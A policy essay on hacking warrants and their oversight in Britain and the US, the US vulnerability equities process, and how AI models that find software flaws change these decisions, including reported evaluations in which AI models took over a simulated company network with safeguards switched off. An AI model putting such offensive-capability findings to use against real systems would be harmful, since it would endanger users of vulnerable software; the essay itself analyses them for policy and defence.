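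The EncroChat case raised the same problem, with weaker evidence about each person. When French police extracted messages from the network's phones in 2020, Britain's National Crime Agency obtained a hacking warrant to cover the roughly 10,000 users in the UK. Owning such a phone was legal, and the agency's case rested on its assessment that the users were overwhelmingly criminals. The software took their messages, not just their addresses. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, held that the agency had obtained the warrant lawfully.

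In both cases the judge could not assess individual suspects, only a rule for selecting them. Reviewing the rule is still a real check if the judge asks how many innocent people it is likely to catch and how much data the software will take from each. The check weakens as the description of the group becomes looser.

In January 2021, in a case brought by Privacy International, the High Court rejected the government's argument that an older law, the Intelligence Services Act 1994, allowed ministers to issue hacking warrants for broad classes of property. It relied on 18th-century cases in which judges had condemned general warrants, which let the king's messengers decide whose house to search. The court said that Parliament would have to use clear words to bring such warrants back. A valid warrant had to be specific enough for an official to tell from the document which property it covered,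 without using personal judgement to decide who belonged in the class.

By then, however, Parliament had passed a different law, the 2016 Act, which expressly lets a hacking warrant cover a group of people who share a common purpose, equipment that people may be using for a particular activity, or several people's equipment in a single investigation. Officials call these thematic warrants. Most hacking with a connection to Britain now needs a warrant under that Act, so the ruling left much of the practice in place. The ruling still applies to the 1994 power, which covers physical property as well as computers. Ministers used that power 436 times in 2024, according to IPCO, and they do not need a Judicial Commissioner's approval to use it.

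IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* describes a review prompted by agencies and police forces interpreting the thematic categories inconsistently. IPCO discussed its findings with the Home Office in 2024 and was still waiting for the department's views when it wrote its next report. If two forces read the same category differently, a commissioner may be approving something broader than the category's wording suggests.

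### When the judge does not know how the tool works

In 2013 the FBI asked Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge in Texas, for permission to hack a computer that someone had used in a bank fraud. The agents did not know where the computer was. Their software would search its files, record its location and take photographs with its camera for 30 days. Smith refused, partly because the application hardly explained how the agents would find the right machine. The computer might be in a library or an internet café, or a family might share it, and the camera would photograph whoever used it. Smith could see these problems without the source code, from a description of what the software did and some thought about where it might end up.

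Other questions do depend on the code, such as whether the tool can alter files, leaves the phone open to other attackers, or collects more than the warrant allows. In the Scarfo case, the judge examined classified details of the recorder in private, and the defence received only a summary. In one of the Playpen prosecutions, against a school employee named Jay Michaud, a judge ordered the FBI to show the defence its exploit. The FBI refused, the judge excluded the evidence, and in 2017 the government dropped the case to keep the exploit secret. But that challenge came more than a year after the hack, and only because prosecutors wanted to use the results in court. Intelligence operations rarely lead to a trial, so there is usually no defence lawyer to challenge the tool.

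British commissioners have better technical help than an American magistrate working alone. They can question the applicant and consult IPCO's lawyers, inspectors and panel of technology experts. But the warrant has to describe only the type of equipment and the authorised conduct, not the particular exploit. IPCO also gives an example of an inadequate description from ordinary surveillance. In 2024 the prison service obtained an authorisation for covert equipment with an application that did not clearly describe the equipment, say where it would go or provide for accidental activation. The minister had reportedly received an oral briefing, though the rules required the details in writing. IPCO criticised the application after the authorisation was in place.

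### Do warrants change what agencies do?

Critics of warrants can point to a refusal rate of about a quarter of one per cent and question what the judges contribute. The judges hear only from the agency. The target does not know about the hearing, and nobody else is assigned to argue against the application. *Bulk Surveillance Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Looney, 2023), a doctoral thesis that concentrates on bulk powers, traces the main weaknesses of both the double lock and the tribunal that hears complaints to the secrecy of surveillance. People can hardly challenge a warrant they never learn about. According to *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026), no British court had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance-related order against the government's wishes until November 2026, when the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a secret government notice.

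Judges who hear only one side depend on that side's honesty. IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (July 2026) announced the findings of an inquiry into how MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had given false evidence to the High Court and the tribunal in proceedings about an informant known as Agent X. The BBC opposed MI5 in those proceedings and had its own evidence of what the agency had told a BBC reporter. The risk of an undetected falsehood is arguably greater in a warrant application, because the Judicial Commissioner reading it has no such opponent to expose one.

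An honest agency can also make mistakes that no reader of its warrant application would detect. Martin (2026) reports in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that GCHQ wrongly linked a small number of innocent people to terrorism because it did not know that an internet application worked in an unusual way. Police stopped five people at ports or airports and copied their devices. If GCHQ had used the same intelligence to request a hacking warrant, the request would have looked sound.

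Judges also have limited time. In October 2024, IPCO cut the number of commissioners from 15 to 13 and each commissioner's annual commitment from 90 days to 80. That year, the commissioners considered roughly 7,200 applications that they had the power to refuse. At the new staffing level, each commissioner would have to consider about seven per working day, even with no other duties. Some are routine renewals, but this workload leaves little time to question an application for a complicated hack.

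Defenders of the system reply that the refusal rate measures the wrong thing. Officers, lawyers and a minister or police chief all examine an application before it reaches the commissioner, and they have learned from earlier decisions what will pass. If agencies know a judge is strict, they will stop sending weak applications and refusals will fall. A lax judge would also refuse very few. The rate therefore shows how often the judge and the agency disagree at the last stage, but shows almost nothing about how demanding either is.

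There is some direct evidence of redrafting. Commissioners asked applicants for clarification in 93 cases in 2024, and approved most of them after the applicant supplied more information or revised the request. These cases cover every power except communications data (the records of who contacted whom, and when). Even if all 93 had concerned hacking, they would be only about three per cent of hacking applications. If the screening argument is right, agencies make most of the improvements internally, before a commissioner sees the application, so outsiders cannot count them.

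The second reply is that having to write down reasons affects the officer who writes them. An officer who has to explain why call records would not be enough must at least consider getting them. The document also gives inspectors a fixed account to compare later with the operation. This seems plausible, but officers may learn which phrases work. In 2024, inspectors warned police against treating one type of standing authorisation for informants to commit minor offences as an administrative process, which suggests that written reasons can turn into boilerplate.

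Three kinds of evidence could help settle the dispute. IPCO could publish how many hacking applications agencies withdrew or narrowed before a final decision, grouped by what changed. A second group of judges could review a sample of approved applications without knowing the outcome, while a security-cleared lawyer argued the target's side. If they rejected one in ten, the present approval rate would look much too high. Researchers with clearance could also compare each application's predictions with what the operation found: whether the phone belonged to the suspect, whether it held the expected evidence, and how many other people's messages officers collected. A high rate of failed predictions would suggest that judges are approving weak cases, whatever their refusal rate.

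Without that evidence, it goes too far to call warrants a formality, and officials are too confident in them. Judges change some applications, and Smith's refusal shows that one sceptical judge can stop a badly planned hack. But nobody has published a figure for how many unjustified operations the double lock prevents.

### Approval per use for AI

AI companies have begun to control access to models that are good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations, including Apple and the Linux Foundation, access to its Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in their own code. OpenAI chose a broader scheme that gives vetted defenders different tiers of access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber model. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, argue that such schemes give defenders time to patch software before attackers get the same abilities.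 They acknowledge that the schemes also delay the public release of useful products, make it harder for outsiders to verify a company's claims, and cause organisations without access to fall behind. The time gained may be short, since models that anyone can download have tended to trail the best models by about eight months.

Vetted access resembles a warrant because someone has to satisfy a gatekeeper before using a dangerous capability. But a warrant covers a particular operation, while vetted access approves a customer, who can then use the model many times. The gatekeeper is also a company that earns money from granting access, whereas a Judicial Commissioner gains nothing from approving a hack. Elly Rostoum argues in a piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis that Anthropic has in practice been acting as a regulator by setting the terms of access and disclosure. When the company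 wanted to give more trusted organisations access to Mythos, the White House objected on security grounds. The dispute was between a seller and a government whose own agencies use the product, and there was no independent judge to review either side's reasons.

A closer equivalent of the warrant would be separate approval for each dangerous use. For example, a water company might want an AI agent to attack its control systems for three days to test whether they can withstand it. The application could have the same six parts as a hacking warrant: the network addresses the agent may touch, the purpose of the test, why testing a copy of the system would not be enough, the permitted techniques, the end date, and what happens to any passwords the agent finds. The approver could check that the company owns the systems and has consented. If a state agency wanted to use the agent against a suspect,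 a judge would decide instead.

The method would be the hardest part to fill in, because nobody can list in advance the steps of an agent that chooses its own route. The approver would instead have to forbid certain actions and require complete logs and a way to stop the agent. Particularity would also require describing the target in technical terms. The Anthropic test involving a real company and its fictional namesake showed that a company's name would not be enough. Limits on the agent would have to be built into its network connection as well as its instructions, because a written limit does not physically prevent the agent from crossing it.

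This process is feasible for a few thousand serious operations a year but would be unworkable for ordinary use of a model. If users made a million security-related requests a day and each approver handled seven, roughly the British commissioners' rate, the system would need more than 140,000 approvers working every day. Most of the requests would be harmless, such as a student asking why a program crashes, and the disadvantages of a long wait for permission would outweigh the benefit of the check.

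British surveillance law has already had to adapt to this difference in scale. Police and other bodies make hundreds of thousands of requests a year for communications data, which are usually less intrusive than a hack. Trained IPCO staff, not judges, decide most of them. EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) gives IPCO's figures for 2025 as 349,097 applications submitted and 316,961 authorised. The gap of about nine per cent is far larger than the refusal rate for hacking, though it is not a refusal rate, since staff return some applications for more work. It suggests that reviewers can scrutinise applications even at high volume.

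That check is already under strain. IPCO says communications data applications rose by 31.5 per cent between 2020 and 2024, while its budget for 2025/26 fell by about four per cent. Staff aim to answer urgent requests within six hours and routine ones within six working days. Police responded by marking more requests as urgent than the rules allowed, which threatened to make the priority system useless. Users of an AI approval scheme would also have an incentive to overstate urgency, and they could use software to submit thousands of requests at a time.

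Large-scale AI use therefore needs automated limits and checks on customers, with human approval reserved for a small number of serious acts. It is hard to decide which requests count as one act. A hacker who wants to break into a hospital can ask a model to explain a piece of code, then to find a flaw in it, then to write a test for that flaw, perhaps from three different accounts. Each request may look like routine maintenance, and none would reach the person who can refuse it.

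## How governments decide whether to disclose or keep a software flaw

A judge considering a hacking warrant looks at the harm to the suspect and to the people the suspect writes to. But the flaw that lets police into one phone exposes everyone who owns the same model, and a warrant does not protect them. An equities review addresses that wider risk by weighing keeping the flaw secret against having it fixed. "Equities" is Washington jargon for the stakes that different agencies have in a decision.

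Security researchers who look for flaws to get them fixed tell the software's maker, and mostly argue about how long to wait before publishing. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, publishes the details 90 days after it reports a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the wait will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. In an equities review, officials must first decide whether to tell the maker at all. If they keep a flaw secret, no deadline forces them to reveal it later.

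### How the American process began

The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) grew out of a 2008 directive in which President George W. Bush told several departments to plan how offensive hacking could help defend American systems (Willcockson, 2021, *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*). Officials wrote the first charter in 2010 and classified it, but agencies largely failed to follow it for the next three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, said that only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and that it did so internally without involving the National Security Council (Zero Day, *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*).

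The public learned of the process in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to spy. In denying this, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) revealed that the government had a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws and that the process favoured disclosure.

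Later that month Daniel published a blog post with nine questions that officials ask about a flaw. They include how widely people use the affected product, how badly the government needs the intelligence the flaw could provide, whether it could get that intelligence another way, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether the government could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. Daniel added that there were "no hard and fast rules".

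A lawsuit forced the government to release a redacted version of the 2010 charter in 2016. The new charter of November 2017 put the National Security Council in charge and required officials to put the public's interest in secure systems first unless there was a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

### The route of a single flaw

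Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a popular office router. If the flaw is new to the government and not publicly known, it should go through these steps:

1. The NSA sends the secretariat of the process a description of the flaw and a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The NSA also runs the secretariat.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other agencies. They have five business days to say whether disclosing or keeping the flaw would affect their work.
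3. Experts from the interested agencies try to agree. If they cannot, the Equities Review Board votes.
4. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials through the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the NSA normally tells the router's maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year until the government discloses it, somebody else makes it public, or the maker patches it.

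The board can also act between yearly reviews. If the government learns that a foreign state or criminals are exploiting the router flaw, board members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

Some board members come from bodies that hack, such as the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command. Others come from departments with more interest in defence or trade, including Homeland Security, Treasury and Commerce. Several have an interest in both hacking and defence. The Justice Department, for example, prosecutes hackers and oversees the FBI, which hacks suspects. Nobody on the board comes from outside government, and civil liberties groups objected to this when they saw the first charter.

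The 2017 criteria expand on Daniel's questions. Officials consider how easily an attacker could find and use the flaw, what damage could follow, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these defensive concerns against the flaw's value for intelligence and police work. They also consider how American companies and foreign relations would be affected if people discovered that the government knew about the flaw. The board also has options between full disclosure and full secrecy. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, tell only selected organisations, or let the maker know by unspecified "indirect means".

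Britain's GCHQ published an outline of its own equities process in November 2018. It also starts from a position of disclosure, and it reviews decisions to keep a flaw at least once a year. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first, and harder cases go to a board that can include other departments. The head of the NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs a committee above the board. This gives a senior role to someone responsible for defence, but that person works for the same organisation as the hackers. GCHQ has disclosed some serious flaws, including BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that Microsoft credited the NCSC with reporting in 2019. It was serious enough that Microsoft issued patches even for versions of Windows it had stopped supporting.

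### How bought flaws escape review

The American board never debates some of the flaws that agencies use, because agencies can exempt those they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. They must still report each exempted flaw to the board's chair and tell the other members how many flaws they have exempted.

Without the exemption, some sellers would refuse to deal with the US government, because an agency might report a zero-day to its maker before they could sell it to other customers. But those sellers may already have other customers. Officials can at least hope that nobody else has a flaw they bought exclusively, but when a non-disclosure agreement protects further sales, they should assume that somebody else has the flaw or soon will. The exemption therefore removes from review some of the flaws that most need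 reviewing.

Bought flaws may also be easier for others to find. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied the records of a private exploit developer for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Flaws the developer had bought from outsiders lasted an average of 1.4 years, compared with 6.9 years in the main sample. There were few bought flaws, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

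An agency may also buy access to a device without learning how the method works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The bureau said it had not bought the technical details of the method, and so had too little information to submit a flaw for review. Much commercial spyware works this way, because the vendor keeps the exploits and the agency sees only the messages they collect. An equities review can't assess a flaw that no official has seen, but rules on buying spyware could close this gap.

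### What the published record shows

The government has said that it discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviews, but for years it gave no numbers to support this. The first count came in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page that Senator Ron Wyden published as the Biden administration was ending. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time, and the board had chosen to keep the other ten in earlier years.

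If those 29 were 90 per cent of the new flaws the board considered, it kept about three. ODNI did not publish the number kept, so this estimate assumes that the government's claim held for that year. The percentage also gives a minor bug the same weight as a way into every Windows computer, and it excludes exempted flaws.

The ten reversals are evidence that the yearly reconsideration is more than a formality. It would help to know why the board reversed these decisions. If it learned that other attackers were using the flaws, outsiders could start to estimate how often rivals find flaws the US government is keeping secret. The agencies gave up little by disclosing the flaws if they had stopped being useful.

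ODNI also reported that it did not know how many of the 39 flaws had been patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. This gap is strange because the process exists partly to get flaws fixed. The law required similar appendices going back to 2018, but only the one for 2023 was public when Zero Day reported on it.

Estimates of the total stockpile are even rougher. At the Defcon hacker conference in 2016, Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, asked the audience how many flaws the NSA was holding. Most people guessed at least hundreds. Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016) reports that Healey used interviews, budget information and public documents to argue that this was far too high. Even a small stockpile can do great damage, as the best-known case of a kept flaw showed.

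EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Microsoft and many journalists have traced it to the NSA, but the US government has never officially acknowledged this (Gaudion, 2024, *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile*). The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years. After learning of a theft, the agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April.

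In May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, malware that locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In June, a Russian attack known as NotPetya used the same exploit. Gaudion puts the losses from the two attacks in the billions of dollars.

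Many users had still not installed Microsoft's patch when WannaCry spread two months after its release, so disclosure alone would not have protected everyone. Disclosure several years earlier would have given them much longer to install it, and many would have replaced their old computers in the meantime. The government has never said whether EternalBlue went through the VEP. If the NSA found the flaw by about 2012, as the reports suggest, the process had been written down but was little used then.

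### When keeping a flaw pays

The core of the decision fits in one line. Keeping a flaw for another year pays if

**V > r × L**

where V is the value of the intelligence that the flaw will provide that year, r is the chance that someone else will find the flaw during the year, and L is the loss if they use it.

Suppose the router flaw would provide intelligence worth $10 million, and a hostile finder could do $100 million of damage. Keeping the flaw is worthwhile if the chance of a hostile party finding it is below 10 per cent. Ablon and Bogart's best-known estimate of that chance is 5.7 per cent, which makes the expected loss $5.7 million and favours keeping the flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found an overall rate of 12.7 per cent across several products, which raises the expected loss to $12.7 million and favours disclosure. The right choice therefore depends on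 which estimate better fits the router.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly chance of rediscovery (r) | Keeping pays only if L is less than |
|---|---|---|
| Private exploit developer's stockpile | 5.7% | 17.5 times V |
| Chrome browser | 10.8% | 9.3 times V |
| All products in the Harvard study by Herr and colleagues | 12.7% | 7.9 times V |
| Android phones | 21.9% | 4.6 times V |

Suppose L is $5 billion for a flaw like the one behind EternalBlue. Even the lowest estimate of the chance of rediscovery, 5.7 per cent a year, then means an expected loss of $285 million a year. To justify keeping the flaw, an agency would need to show that it provides at least that much value each year, and more than the agency could get by other means.

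The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart used data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and counted how often an outsider publicly disclosed a flaw that the exploit's developer was keeping secret. Herr and colleagues collected more than 2,600 flaws, mostly serious ones, from the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same flaw before a patch became public.

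Researchers who report flaws to Google or Mozilla often work on the same popular products with the same automated bug-finders. Exploit developers may rely more on slow manual analysis, which turns up different flaws. Some of the flaws in the Harvard data may also be useless to an attacker. Data from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, also suggest that the flaws agencies want most are harder to find. People rediscovered 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws in that data, compared with 28.1 per cent of those one severity level down.

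The Harvard figures may also be too low. The count stops once a patch is public, so a quick patch leaves little time to record a second finder, and criminals who find a flaw do not report it. An earlier version of the study put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 per cent, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The researchers then removed duplicates from the same person or from Google's automated testing, and the Chrome and Firefox rates fell by about three percentage points.

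RAND's 5.7 per cent is the median across one-year periods, and it assumes that the owner throws out publicly known flaws at the end of each period. Ablon and Bogart separately analysed how long 127 of the exploits survived. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months. The average life was 6.9 years, which implies a yearly risk of about 13 per cent if the risk is constant, very close to the overall Harvard figure. This analysis left out flaws in abandoned products that nobody will ever patch, which pushes the rate up. Even so, 5.7 per cent looks too low for a newly found flaw in a product that its maker still supports. An executive named Brown at the exploit seller Exodus suggested an even higher risk in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, saying that the average shelf life was closer to one year.

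The studies' findings differ even more on short-term use. In the RAND data, the chance that a flaw would become public within 90 days was below one per cent. In the Harvard data, someone else reported 6.9 per cent of Chrome flaws and 13.9 per cent of Android flaws within a month of the first report. Daniel's idea of using a flaw briefly and then disclosing it looks safe based on the RAND data but fairly risky based on the Harvard data.

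The inequality depends on how often a hostile party finds the flaw and uses it, which neither study measures exactly. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND data, which record when flaws became public. If a friendly researcher finds the router flaw and reports it, the flaw loses its intelligence value but no attack results. A foreign spy who finds it and stays quiet may cause a great deal of harm without appearing in either dataset. Herr and colleagues say they cannot make a strong claim about flaws held by intelligence agencies, because too little is known about what those flaws are like. Both studies also predate AI models that find flaws. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) regard such models as a reason to change the process.

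The inequality also leaves out theft, which is how EternalBlue leaked. A five per cent yearly chance of someone stealing the router exploit would raise the total risk from RAND's estimate of 5.7 per cent to nearly 11 per cent, making disclosure the better choice. An agency that stores its exploits insecurely should therefore keep fewer of them.

The case for keeping the flaw is stronger, however, if the router contains dozens of similar ones. Fixing one then gives users little protection, because a determined attacker will find another, so L should include only the losses that disclosure would prevent. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that the low overlap in their data could mean that flaws are plentiful, hard to find, or both. Either explanation supports keeping some flaws, but if millions of people use the software, the losses can still be large enough to outweigh a small r.

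Officials cannot measure L with much confidence. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft finds it hard to judge the risk from many flaws, because other companies build its code into medical devices, banking machines and other systems. The agencies know more about V, but they have a reason to exaggerate it, because the agency that keeps a flaw gets the intelligence while hospitals and businesses suffer most of the harm if something goes wrong.

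### A statute, a default or an audit

The VEP is a presidential policy, so a president can rewrite it. Congress has put only the annual reporting duty into law, although an administration must tell the intelligence committees if it changes the process. Healey told Zero Day that the Trump administration might decide that agencies disclose too much and switch the default to "keep unless there is a reason to disclose".

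In May 2017, days after the WannaCry attack, senators introduced the PATCH Act, which would have established the review board in law, but Congress did not pass it. Willcockson later argued for a statute that would make disclosure to the maker the default and require more openness about how officials justify keeping a flaw. The statute would not require agencies to announce flaws to the public before the maker could fix them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted to go further by requiring governments to report flaws to makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them.

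The default matters because r and L are so uncertain. If the NSA says the router flaw is worth $10 million and the Commerce Department says the risk is higher, nobody can prove either of them right. A legal presumption of disclosure would protect the router's users in such cases by requiring the NSA to disclose the flaw unless it made a convincing argument for keeping it secret. The 2017 charter already contains a similar presumption, but no court can enforce it, and outsiders cannot see how often the board sets it aside.

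Officials reply that they need secrecy and room for judgement. Rob Joyce, the White House official who presented the 2017 charter, argued that the government needs some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). A patch can end an operation that took years to build. Willcockson cites a case reported in 2021 in which Google exposed exploits that Western government operatives were allegedly using against terrorists. A former American official said that not all US allies could rebuild such operations quickly. A rigid legal test could also delay the use of a flaw during a hostage crisis, or force officials to disclose it halfway through.

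This is a good argument against fixed rules for the outcome of each case, but a much weaker one against requiring agencies to submit for review every flaw they understand well enough to describe, or against checking afterwards whether they did. A statute could let agencies use a flaw in an emergency and still require a review within days, as British law does for urgent hacking warrants.

Gaudion proposes that the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who audits the intelligence agencies from within the executive branch, audit the stockpile. This would not require a new statute for the VEP. The Inspector General's staff can read classified files, so they could test whether agencies define a reportable flaw in the same way, count the flaws that contracts exempt, and compare the board's earlier risk estimates with what happened later. Such an audit would give much better evidence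 about r for government-held flaws than the RAND or Harvard data. However, the Inspector General's independence is limited because a president can dismiss them, as Trump did in 2020, and agencies do not have to follow an audit's recommendations.

An audit would also test how much secrecy the process needs. The details of an unpatched flaw must stay secret if agencies are going to use it, but ODNI published the figure of 39 without naming any products. It could also publish the number of flaws kept and the number exempted by contract, since an adversary could not learn from either figure which products to avoid.

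## Vulnerability decisions when AI finds the flaws

The US government disclosed 39 flaws through its equities review in fiscal year 2023. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found 231 flaws rated critical or important in a single Microsoft product, the document-sharing software SharePoint, Renee Dudley and Doris Burke reported for ProPublica. By mid-May the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them. AI casts doubt on two conditions that let an equities review work: flaws are rare enough for a committee to discuss one at a time, and a flaw that nobody else has found may stay hidden for years.

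### From candidate to patch

The best public figures on finding flaws in bulk come from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos for defence. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

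Anthropic also ran Mythos on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The model first flags a crash or a suspicious piece of code as a candidate. An outside security firm then usually reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is. The project's maintainers get a private report, write a patch and release it. Far fewer flaws have reached the end of this process than the start:

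| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) and cover several Claude models. For May, The Hacker News (2026) reported the number confirmed, and Coopersmith (2026) copied the last two totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

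The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they examined, but by November they had examined only about one in six. Maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without this check, so some of those may be false alarms. The model also tends to rate flaws as more serious than they are. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 candidates that it rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were that serious.

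Maintainers had patched 6 per cent of the reported flaws by May and 12 per cent by November. The number reported but not known to be patched rose over that period from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code move faster. Users of another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Outsiders have had trouble checking these claims. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found only one flaw explicitly credited to Glasswing in an early search of public records, but by November the programme's findings had received 733 public identifiers. Anthropic also publishes a coded fingerprint of each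 finding that it has reported or plans to report, so anyone can check that the details match once they are released. This makes it hard to rewrite a finding later, but outsiders cannot yet examine the thousands that remain secret.

Glasswing accounts for only a small share of the flaws being disclosed. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that software makers and researchers had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. It also describes outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase that may have come from rushed patches. If so, disclosure carries a risk that the equities debate has mostly ignored, because a rushed patch can also take a system down.

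### Getting into a network

Finding a flaw is only one step in a break-in, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out the others. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, the best model had only just beaten a small, weakly defended network.

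The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category.

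There is less evidence of what attackers are doing with such models. A witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in June that zero-days developed with AI were probably already in use. But as of November, experts had not seen exploitation of flaws rise in line with their discovery. That is somewhat reassuring about criminals, whose attacks usually become visible, but less so about spies, who try to keep anyone from detecting the flaws they use.

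### The inequality with a higher chance of rediscovery

Keeping a flaw secret for a year is worthwhile if the value of the intelligence (V) is greater than the chance that someone else finds the flaw (r) multiplied by the loss if they use it (L). The published estimates of r range from about 6 to 22 per cent a year, and all predate models like Mythos.

Recent evidence suggests that r is now higher. VulnCheck describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that another team, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's models also keep finding the same bugs as each other. According to *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026), the company lowered its November totals partly because many reported findings duplicated its own earlier ones. A finder may not even need to start from scratch. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), a developer describes using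 AI agents to find an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before a patch was public.

However, the newer model found ten times as many flaws in Firefox as the older one, so an agency could have kept a flaw that the older model missed and reasonably felt safe until the newer one arrived. The risk that someone else will find a kept flaw may therefore jump with each new model. It also depends on who can use the model. On one AISI test network, models that anyone can download trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months, according to The Decoder. A fixed-length test cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's older models and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

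Nobody has published a yearly rediscovery rate for flaws that current models can find, so the two higher rates below are only illustrations. The table uses the earlier example of a router flaw that would provide $10 million of intelligence in a full year and could cause $100 million of damage. A rival's discovery can also end the operation early, so the last column reduces V accordingly. If the risk is constant through the year, the flaw stays useful for r ÷ −ln(1 − r) of the year on average.

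| Yearly chance of rediscovery (r) | Expected loss | Expected intelligence value |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | $5.7 million | $9.7 million |
| 12.7% | $12.7 million | $9.4 million |
| 30% | $30 million | $8.4 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $7.2 million |

The losses in the table assume that every finder is an attacker, but many people who run these models are trying to fix flaws. If four in five finders report the flaw to the router's maker, the expected loss at 50 per cent falls to $10 million, which is still more than the intelligence is worth. Keeping the flaw would be worthwhile only if fewer than about one finder in seven were hostile.

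The patching backlog weakens the case for disclosure. If the maker is slow or users ignore the update, telling the maker might prevent only half of that $10 million loss. Disclosure would then save $5 million but sacrifice intelligence worth $7.2 million, so the agency should keep the flaw secret. The case for disclosure therefore depends on makers releasing patches quickly and users installing them, as well as on rediscovery.

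Officials can also use AI to estimate r for a particular flaw. Before the board votes, the NSA could run widely available models on the router's software many times and count how often they find the flaw. If the models usually find it, the agency should assume that others will too. A failure to find it would be weaker evidence, because the next model might succeed. The NSA would therefore need to repeat the test whenever a much better model came out. It would also have to run the test on its own computers, since anyone who read a developer's logs could learn what the agency was looking for.

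### Fewer exploits for the state, or more?

Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, describes the worry that faster discovery will use up the flaws state hackers depend on. Mozilla's 271 repairs presumably removed some that an intelligence agency might have wanted. Anthropic expects developers to eventually catch bugs before releasing their software, which would leave even fewer flaws to exploit.

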